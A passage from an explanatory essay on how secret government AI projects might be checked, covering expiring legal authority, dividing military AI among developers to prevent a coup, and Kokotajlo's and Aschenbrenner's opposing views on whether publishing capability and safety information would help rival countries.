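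With an expiry date, delay would work against the project. Legal authority to run or pay for a secret AI system could lapse after 90 days, for example, unless legislators voted to renew it. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow by about two-thirds between votes, compared with eightfold if the authority lasted a year. Legislators might renew the authority without looking closely, particularly in a crisis. A president might also obtain a secret legal opinion that the limit did not bind him. The rule would therefore work best if people outside his control, such as the owners of the data centres, had to switch the computers off when the authority lapsed.

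None of these measures would help much once leaders could ignore everyone else. Davidson and his co-authors therefore also recommend keeping control of AI divided, with armed forces using several independent AI developers and no one person commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought's earlier paper applies similar reasoning to the developers, arguing that a single national project with formal checks and balances might be able to ignore them once it had enormous power. It tentatively concludes that merging the projects would do more harm than good. This directly challenges Aschenbrenner's plan, which would bring the leading companies together under the government he trusts to restrain them.

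### Whether openness would help rivals

Aschenbrenner worries most that China will steal American AI. He argues that a lead of only a few months could be decisive, and that someone could explain the key algorithmic ideas in a one-hour call. He therefore wants the government to vet researchers, monitor them constantly and move them to secure sites. A rival might also learn from public reports exactly how far behind it was, and try harder. Katzke and Futerman warn that a country might even attack American data centres if it believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage.

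Kokotajlo used to think openness would intensify the race, but he changed his mind. He now expects rivals to go nearly as fast as they can whatever American companies announce. He also expects the Chinese government to learn about the most advanced systems by spying, whether or not the American public hears of them. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Kokotajlo would still keep a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, away from terrorists. But he thinks publishing what a system can do and why its makers consider it safe would mostly tell China things it already knew or could not use to go faster.

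This is a good answer for test results and safety arguments, but a less convincing one for giving 10,000 researchers access, because a few might work for a rival, which could learn a lot by questioning the model. The answer also depends on American security being poor. If Aschenbrenner's precautions worked, China would know less, so public reports would give away more. But the same precautions would make employees less likely to leak, so citizens would depend more on those reports. Publishing test scores while keeping the methods secret would still help a rival much less than a stolen model would, and voters would learn of a dangerous capability while they could still object.
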